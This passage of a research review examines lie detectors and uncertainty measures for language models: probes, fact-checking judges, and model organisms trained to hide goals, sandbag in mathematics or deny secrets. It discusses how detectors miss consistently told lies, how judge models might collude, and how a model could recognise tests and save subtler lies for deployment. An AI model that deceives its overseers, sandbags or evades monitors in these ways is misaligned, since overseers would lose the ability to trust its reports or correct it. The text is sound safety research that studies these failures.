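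The Anthropic work includes one much better result, an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 from simple prompting of Qwen3-235B, a larger model. But the task was easier than AISI's. Many of the lies were about facts that a large model knows, and the pressure to lie often appeared in the conversation, so a capable reader could catch them without knowing anything about the speaker's internal state. A language model also assigned the final labels by reading the same transcripts, which may favour detectors that judge in a similar way. Models were generally better at judging whether another AI had lied than at judging their own honesty.

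### Judges that already know the answer

A reader's own knowledge also helped greatly in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a July 2026 competition in which 19 teams built lie detectors for three families of open models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led for most of the month. Its detectors reached a mean AUROC of 0.945 with access to the models' internals and 0.926 without it. A rival team overtook it on the last day with about 0.97 and 0.95. These scores are on the validation data, which the teams could test on repeatedly. The organisers had not yet announced results on the hidden test set when EleutherAI wrote its published account of its entry.

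EleutherAI's main method works mostly by checking facts. A small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, first answers the question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then breaks the reply into claims and judges whether any are false or misleading. Many of the lies in the development data were easy to catch this way, such as the statement that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta. Access to the suspect model's internals raised the AUROC by only about 0.02.

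The two validation sets, Iris and Notus, differed greatly in difficulty. The organisers' baseline, a language model judge, had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on Iris but only 0.56 on Notus. A baseline version of the Did-You-Lie probe averaged 0.565 across both sets. EleutherAI considers Iris too easy to be very informative, but its own detectors stayed at about 0.9 on Notus, so their success was not due to Iris alone.

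In a separate experiment, EleutherAI showed how a judge can detect a lie that is worded identically to an honest reply. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. They attached the same apology for not knowing the answer to all 120. Three judges still separated the false claims of ignorance from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question separated them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to know similar things.

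A judge's own knowledge helps it detect sandbagging on general knowledge, which semantic entropy can miss. That knowledge doesn't help when the facts are private, such as how an unpublished drug trial ended or what goal another model has. In EleutherAI's experiment, the judges did no better than chance when the denials concerned the model itself and no outside fact could settle them.

Probes don't require the correct answer, but EleutherAI found them unpredictable. The group tested five linear probes on many different deception datasets, and each probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset. The final entry used a single probe, and only for conversations that involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check.

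### What the probes respond to

One reason for such reversals is that probes pick up other properties that accompany honesty in their training data, as in Jayabahu's game. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for these properties directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by having models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.901.

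Each character's answers came with its own system prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.328, which means the probe tended to give the false answers higher honesty scores. The result is somewhat ambiguous because the researchers count anything that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief as a lie. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would also score badly, even though it might be reading the model correctly.

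Another of their tests involves no characters. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, as "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, as "[11]". The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.141, so it mostly tracked whether the model obeyed the formatting instruction. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5. Tracking obedience is a flaw in a detector of strategic deception, because a deceptive model can follow every formatting instruction while lying about the substance.

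The researchers then trained a simple linear probe on examples in which obedience and truth conflict. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Better training data can therefore help a lot, at least with confusions that someone has thought of. Others probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

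### Larger probes on the same models

In October 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, published *Telling FIBS*, the most direct improvement on AISI's results. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, nearly all of which contain the evidence needed to label them. Their most complex probe reads six layers of the network and all the tokens of the last question and answer. On the Qwen 3.6 versions of AISI's seven types of model organism, it had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe across both Qwen versions.

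Differences between the tests may account for part of this gain. In that comparison, FAR.AI's probe was run on the denials with the model's reasoning still in the conversation, where the hidden belief is spelled out. With the reasoning removed, the median was 0.91 over eight models, including one that FAR.AI had trained. Simpler probes trained on the same data but limited to one layer reached 0.74 to 0.86, so the larger design seems to account for between just under half and all of the improvement, depending on the layer. Even so, the earlier probes had failed on much the same models, and the improvement is too large for an easier test alone to explain.

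Token probabilities worked equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and no probe. After the denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probability of an admission with that of another denial. The signal remained even though the models had been trained to deny their secret.

An AUROC of 0.91 still leaves many lies undetected when false alarms have to be rare. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the token probabilities 39%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's denial is a lie. If such a detector flags the denial, the chance rises to

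0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.83.

If the detector stays silent, the chance falls only to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.13.

An alarm is therefore well worth investigating, which is enough for the weak hope. The strong hope depends on trusting the model when the detector raises no alarm, but the chance of a lie is then still 13%, and the auditor needs it to be 5% or less. To reach 5%, the detector would have to catch about 79% of lies with the same rate of false alarms. Repeating the question would help less than it seems, because a detector that misses a model's lie once may well miss it every time.

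Results also varied widely around the median from model to model. FAR.AI's own model recommends a fictional computing company to business customers and denies having any such goal, and the probe caught 94% of these denials. It caught only 5% of the lies told by the model that underperforms in mathematics. The AUROC for that model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of it answering a mathematics question badly. FAR.AI's explanation is that the example activated the model's belief about itself. The example also put evidence of the lie into the conversation, which could have helped the probe even without activating that belief.

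The model that promotes the computing company does so only when the system prompt marks the user as a business customer. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the probe flagged 2% of the model's denials. The model behaves like the original Qwen in that setting, so its denials there may be sincere. An auditor who questioned it only in that setting would not learn that it promotes the company to business customers, even with a perfect lie detector.

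FAR.AI tested the probes on politically sensitive questions, which some Chinese models answer with false statements. Nearly all the probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The probes would probably score lower on the excluded answers.

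### No training against the detectors

Cooney and colleagues trained their models to deny a secret, but not to evade the four detectors. They describe training models to evade detection as an important next step, because detectors would have to keep working after such training to support the strong hope. The deceptive models in the Anthropic and FAR.AI experiments were not trained to evade detectors either. FAR.AI's researchers detected a model's lie from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", but nobody had given the model a reason to control those probabilities.

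*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that its researchers successfully trained a model to evade their own method of reading hidden knowledge. This does not show that a model would learn to evade detection without such training, but it does mean that a detector's results on other models can't replace a test on models trained to evade it.

Cooney and colleagues add that such a test might still be too mild. A small research team has far less computing power than the company that trains a leading model, so it may fail to produce the evasion that large-scale training could produce by accident. A capable model might also recognise a test of a lie detector and lie clumsily during it, while saving subtler lies for real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has looked for this behaviour.

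## What the assumption takes away from the claimed safety value

Even detectors built to catch lies can't yet show that a model is honest. Uncertainty signals are meant to do less, so how much the non-adversarial assumption reduces their safety value depends on what researchers have claimed they can do.

### From "a portion" to "the primary safeguard"

In *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues claim progress on "a portion" of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes two approaches. Developers can look for a training method that makes honesty a model's best policy, or for a check that catches false answers while a model is in use. Semantic entropy is such a check, covering confabulations that people might otherwise find plausible. Farquhar and colleagues add that it does not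 guarantee factual answers.

Farquhar was blunter in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's June 2024 announcement of the paper. He called the method "only part of the story" and said the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". The announcement recommends the method for settings where careless errors have serious consequences, such as legal and medical questions.

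Later papers make stronger claims. Kang and colleagues write in their survey that measuring a model's lack of knowledge provides "an effective means of assessing the trustworthiness of model outputs". Their limitations section covers facts that go out of date, scores that are hard to interpret and the cost of training several models, but not deception. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls uncertainty quantification "a key building block for safety guardrails" and an "urgent and central requirement" for agents, which are models that take actions such as booking flights or changing databases. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) includes measures of uncertainty in a programme for aligning AI, on the grounds that they reveal doubt before a model commits to a response.

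The boldest wording of the safety claim comes from critics. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that people widely regard uncertainty quantification as "the primary safeguard" for using language models in high-stakes domains. They reject this view and argue that current methods may create "a deceptive sense of safety".

The evidence for the larger claims is thin even without deception. Oh and colleagues tested three uncertainty signals on GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 handling customer requests in retail and telecoms. The AUROC for predicting whether the agent would fail was between 0.47 and 0.69, which in many cases is close to guessing. They conclude that agents need better methods, so the "central requirement" has not yet been met.

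Loose vocabulary may explain part of the gap between claims and results. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks. In a survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 agreed that the two should be kept separate, but only four said their own work separated them. If a paper presents an uncertainty measure as a way to detect false statements, readers can easily assume that it also detects lies.

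### An argument from Farquhar's concession

A critic could use Farquhar's remark about dangerous failures to argue against the safety value of all research on uncertainty signals. The argument would be that the gravest risks from AI come from models that mislead people on purpose, and that the signals fail on such models, so the research does little to reduce those risks.

Shi and colleagues give some support to the claim about risk, though they offer judgments about the future rather than measurements. They expect the harm from hallucinations to grow roughly in proportion to use, and they note that people can correct such errors one at a time. They say the harm from strategic deception could grow faster than models' capabilities, and that a deceptive model might resist correction. They describe the risks of deception as less certain but potentially more severe.

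But a model can pose a grave risk without deception, for example by confidently recommending the same wrong dose to every patient because of an error in its training data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) lists seven conditions under which AI safety techniques might fail. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share human goals. The others include sudden jumps in capability and training that generalises in dangerous ways. Counting risks other than deception doesn't help the case for semantic entropy much, since it also misses unintentional errors that a model repeats consistently. The critic can object that it misses consistent errors, rather than only deliberate ones, and keep most of the argument.

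The claim that uncertainty signals fail against deception holds for measures of doubt, because a model can repeat a lie without being uncertain. It holds less well for measures of whether the model believes its own statement. In Asad and colleagues' experiment, two of the three main models reported low belief in their deceptive answers, and in FAR.AI's tests, token probabilities after a follow-up question exposed many of the trained lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* supports this distinction. Its deception probes worked almost as well after the researchers removed everything in the activations that correlated with entropy, so almost none of the activations' information about deception was information about entropy.

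These favourable results come from models with no evident reason to hide their beliefs from the researchers. A more defensible premise is that nobody has shown an uncertainty signal still works when a model has such a reason and knows about the measurement.

The conclusion would not quite follow even if both premises were true, because overseers can also measure the uncertainty of a model other than the one they suspect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes AI judges that monitor other AI systems. A judge will often be weaker and cheaper to run than the system it oversees, so it needs to detect cases beyond its ability and request further guidance. Candidate methods for detecting them include using the judge's stated confidence, comparing its sampled answers and probing its activations. Overseers then have to assume that the judge is non-adversarial,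 but not that the suspected model is.

The overseen model can still behave adversarially. The DeepMind researchers warn that it may understand that it is being judged and, for example, produce work that the judge is confident about but gets wrong. The judge might also collude with it by deliberately not reporting bad behaviour. Collusion is easier to test for than a single lie, because a colluding judge has to withhold reports reliably. If it flagged even half the cases, people would probably catch the other model. Testers can therefore show the judge invented examples of bad behaviour and check whether it flags them, provided it can't tell the invented examples from real ones.

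*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that is honest by design and a guardrail that uses its estimates of harm. If the evidence suggests that a strategic actor is pretending to be innocent, the predictor has to include that possibility in its uncertainty, which raises the estimated risk and makes the guardrail more cautious. Uncertainty would then help against deception, but only because the predictor is designed to be honest, whereas current methods assume honesty. Dung and Mai discuss a similar proposal called Scientist AI. They expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a strong incentive to build something else.

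### Present harms and absent motives

Defenders of uncertainty research can reply that honest errors already do serious harm. Shi and colleagues point out that courts have sanctioned lawyers for submitting cases that a language model invented, starting with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. They also cite studies in which models fabricated between 6% and more than 90% of the references they supplied. Many such errors are confabulations, so a filter that catches them prevents real losses. This is a good answer to anyone who calls the research worthless, but the critic's claim was only about the gravest risks.

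Another reply is that current models may lack the motive or skill to deceive strategically. Anthropic found very few clear cover-ups when it monitored real use of Mythos Preview, which is consistent with this. But strategic deception requires situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and some model of what other people believe, and Shi and colleagues find that leading models increasingly show all three. They think the open question is how common strategic deception will become.

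The low observed rates of deception also depend on where researchers have looked. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deceptive outputs and found that 76% tested whether models mislead users, 16% whether they mislead evaluators, and 6% whether they mislead developers or the training process. Evaluators and overseers use uncertainty signals, so the reliability of those signals depends on a kind of deception that few benchmarks test. Even if today's models have no motive to deceive, developers would have to establish this again for each new model, and they couldn't do so with a low uncertainty score.

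### Several layers with the same hole

The most practical argument for uncertainty signals is that an imperfect signal can still be useful alongside others, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai illustrate it with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing.

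A small shared weakness is enough to remove most of the benefit. Suppose that in 1% of cases the model deceives its overseers in a way that defeats all ten techniques, and in the other 99% the techniques fail independently. The chance of harm is then at least 1%, which is a hundred million times the chance if the techniques were fully independent. Dung and Mai judge that deceptive alignment could undermine at least four of the seven alignment techniques they examine, including training on human feedback. They do not examine uncertainty signals, but the same reasoning applies. A lie the model tells consistently can produce low semantic entropy, low per-token entropy and high stated confidence at once, and so pass all three checks.

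Chen and colleagues found that methods of measuring uncertainty often disagree about honest answers. They took the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain and compared the lists in pairs. Only 8% to 22% of the questions on either list appeared on both. They take this as a sign that the methods don't measure the same thing. The methods could also complement one another, if each catches errors the others miss. Under either interpretation, the lists wouldn't help detect a lie that all the methods rate as certain, because it would appear on none of them.

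Layers are more useful when they come from different models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. They therefore gave each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every comparison, by 0.01 to 0.10. The second model usually doesn't share the first model's misconception, and it wouldn't be involved in the first model's lie unless the two colluded. But like EleutherAI's judges, it can contradict a lie only if it has the relevant knowledge.

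### A filter that removes the wrong kind of error

Critics can answer that a partial signal may do harm as well as good, because a low uncertainty score reassures people about answers they should doubt. In an invented example that shows both effects, a model gives 900 correct answers, 100 confabulations and 5 lies. A filter based on semantic entropy removes 80 of the confabulations and 90 of the correct answers, but none of the lies, because the model tells each lie consistently.

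| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 810 |
| Confabulations | 100 | 20 |
| Lies | 5 | 5 |
| False answers as a share of all answers | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Lies as a share of false answers | 4.8% | 20% |
| Lies as a share of all answers | 0.50% | 0.60% |

The filter cuts the number of false answers users see per hundred by more than two thirds, but it also removes a tenth of the correct ones. It removes none of the lies, so they now make up a fifth of the remaining false answers, and their share of all the answers users see rises slightly.

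Missing every lie would barely change the filter's score in an ordinary evaluation. If the filter's decision to keep or remove an answer is the only score, and ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of the share of false answers it removes and the share of correct answers it keeps. Without the lies, that is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85. With the lies included, the filter removes 80 of 105 false answers, and the AUROC falls to 0.83. Chen and colleagues object to average scores because a method can have a respectable AUROC when most cases are easy and still express high confidence in the one error that matters.

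The effect on users depends on how they respond. Suppose they check a random half of the answers they see, and checking always exposes a false answer. Suppose also that a filter might reassure them so much that they check only a tenth.

| | Confabulations accepted | Lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, half of the answers checked | 50 | 2.5 |
| Filter, half of the answers checked | 10 | 2.5 |
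| Filter, a tenth of the answers checked | 18 | 4.5 |

If users keep checking as before, the filter can only reduce the harm from false answers. If they relax, they still accept fewer false answers in total, but almost twice as many lies. Whether they are worse off depends on how harmful a lie is compared with a confabulation. The two effects balance when 50 + 2.5h = 18 + 4.5h, where h is the harm of a lie divided by the harm of a confabulation, which gives h = 16. If an average lie does more than sixteen times as much harm as an average confabulation, users who relax would have been better off without the filter.

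Chen and colleagues do not measure how people react to low scores, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect is plausible, because Shi and colleagues list reduced checking among the harms of overconfident models. Farquhar and colleagues warn readers not to over-rely on their method in their blog post about it. Low scores can also mislead without any deception. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an average semantic entropy of 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones on the misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*. Both are close to zero, so a typical user would see a reassuring score whether the answer was right or wrong.

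Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty measure is useful for safety only if it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They reject the defence that a low uncertainty score is accurate if the model really is sure, and that any failure lies in the model rather than the measure. In their view, a measure that faithfully reports confidence in a falsehood becomes "an accomplice to the error". This argument is persuasive for misconceptions but less so for lies, which an accurate report of belief would expose. If researchers gave up measuring belief in favour of correctness, they would lose their best means of telling a lie from a mistake.

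Their preferred remedy is for researchers to split answers into individual claims and check each one against outside sources such as databases, search engines or formal proofs. This works whether the model is mistaken or lying, because it doesn't rely on the model's internal state, but it requires evidence that someone other than the model can obtain.

### Improving reliability and certifying safety

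The example combines two uses of the same filter. One is to improve average reliability, for which the relevant measure is the fall from 10.4% to 3.0%. A hospital or law firm can measure this improvement on a sample of its own questions. A few undetected lies hardly change the result, and the filter is worth having even if it catches none of them.

The other use is to certify that a particular answer, or the model as a whole, is safe to rely on. Averages are a poor basis for this, because a strategic deceiver lies where lying serves its goal. Suppose the model in the example has a reason to mislead on only ten questions, and the user doesn't know which ten. The model lies on five of them and answers the other five correctly. The filter passes all five lies and, on average, 4.5 of the correct answers. An answer to one of these questions that passes the filter is therefore more likely than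 not to be a lie, even though the filter's overall error rate is 3.0%.

Statistical guarantees don't automatically solve this problem. Chen and colleagues recommend conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual guarantee is an average over many questions. With 1,005 questions, a 90% guarantee allows about 100 misses, so it could still hold if the model lied on five of them. The guarantee also holds only if new questions, and the model's behaviour on them, resemble the examples used to calibrate the method. A model that behaves differently when it matters breaks that condition.

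Chen and colleagues also propose judging uncertainty measures by their worst cases. They borrow the principle from privacy research, where an attack that confidently identifies 0.1% of the people in a dataset is a serious breach, even if it does no better than guessing on average. They would limit false alarms to fewer than one in a thousand correct answers, then count how many confident errors the measure still catches. They also argue that a system is unsafe if it validates even one high-risk hallucination. That standard is unreasonable for improving reliability, because it would reject a filter that prevents most errors. It is closer to what certification requires, but the test would have to include lies as well as confident mistakes.

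Certifying a whole model requires even more evidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for rigorously bounding the probability of harmful output, but only for one fixed prompt and using a classifier to recognise harm. Extending such a bound to a model's honesty across many prompts would require a way to recognise lies and a reason to think that the model behaves the same way in testing as elsewhere.

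If a model lies in one answer out of a thousand, independently each time, the chance that 3,000 answers contain no lies is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An examiner who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, as long as the examiner would have noticed every lie and the test did not make the model behave better. The model in the filter example lies about five times as often, so 3,000 of its answers would contain around 15 lies. An examiner who relied on semantic entropy would find none of them if the model told each lie consistently.
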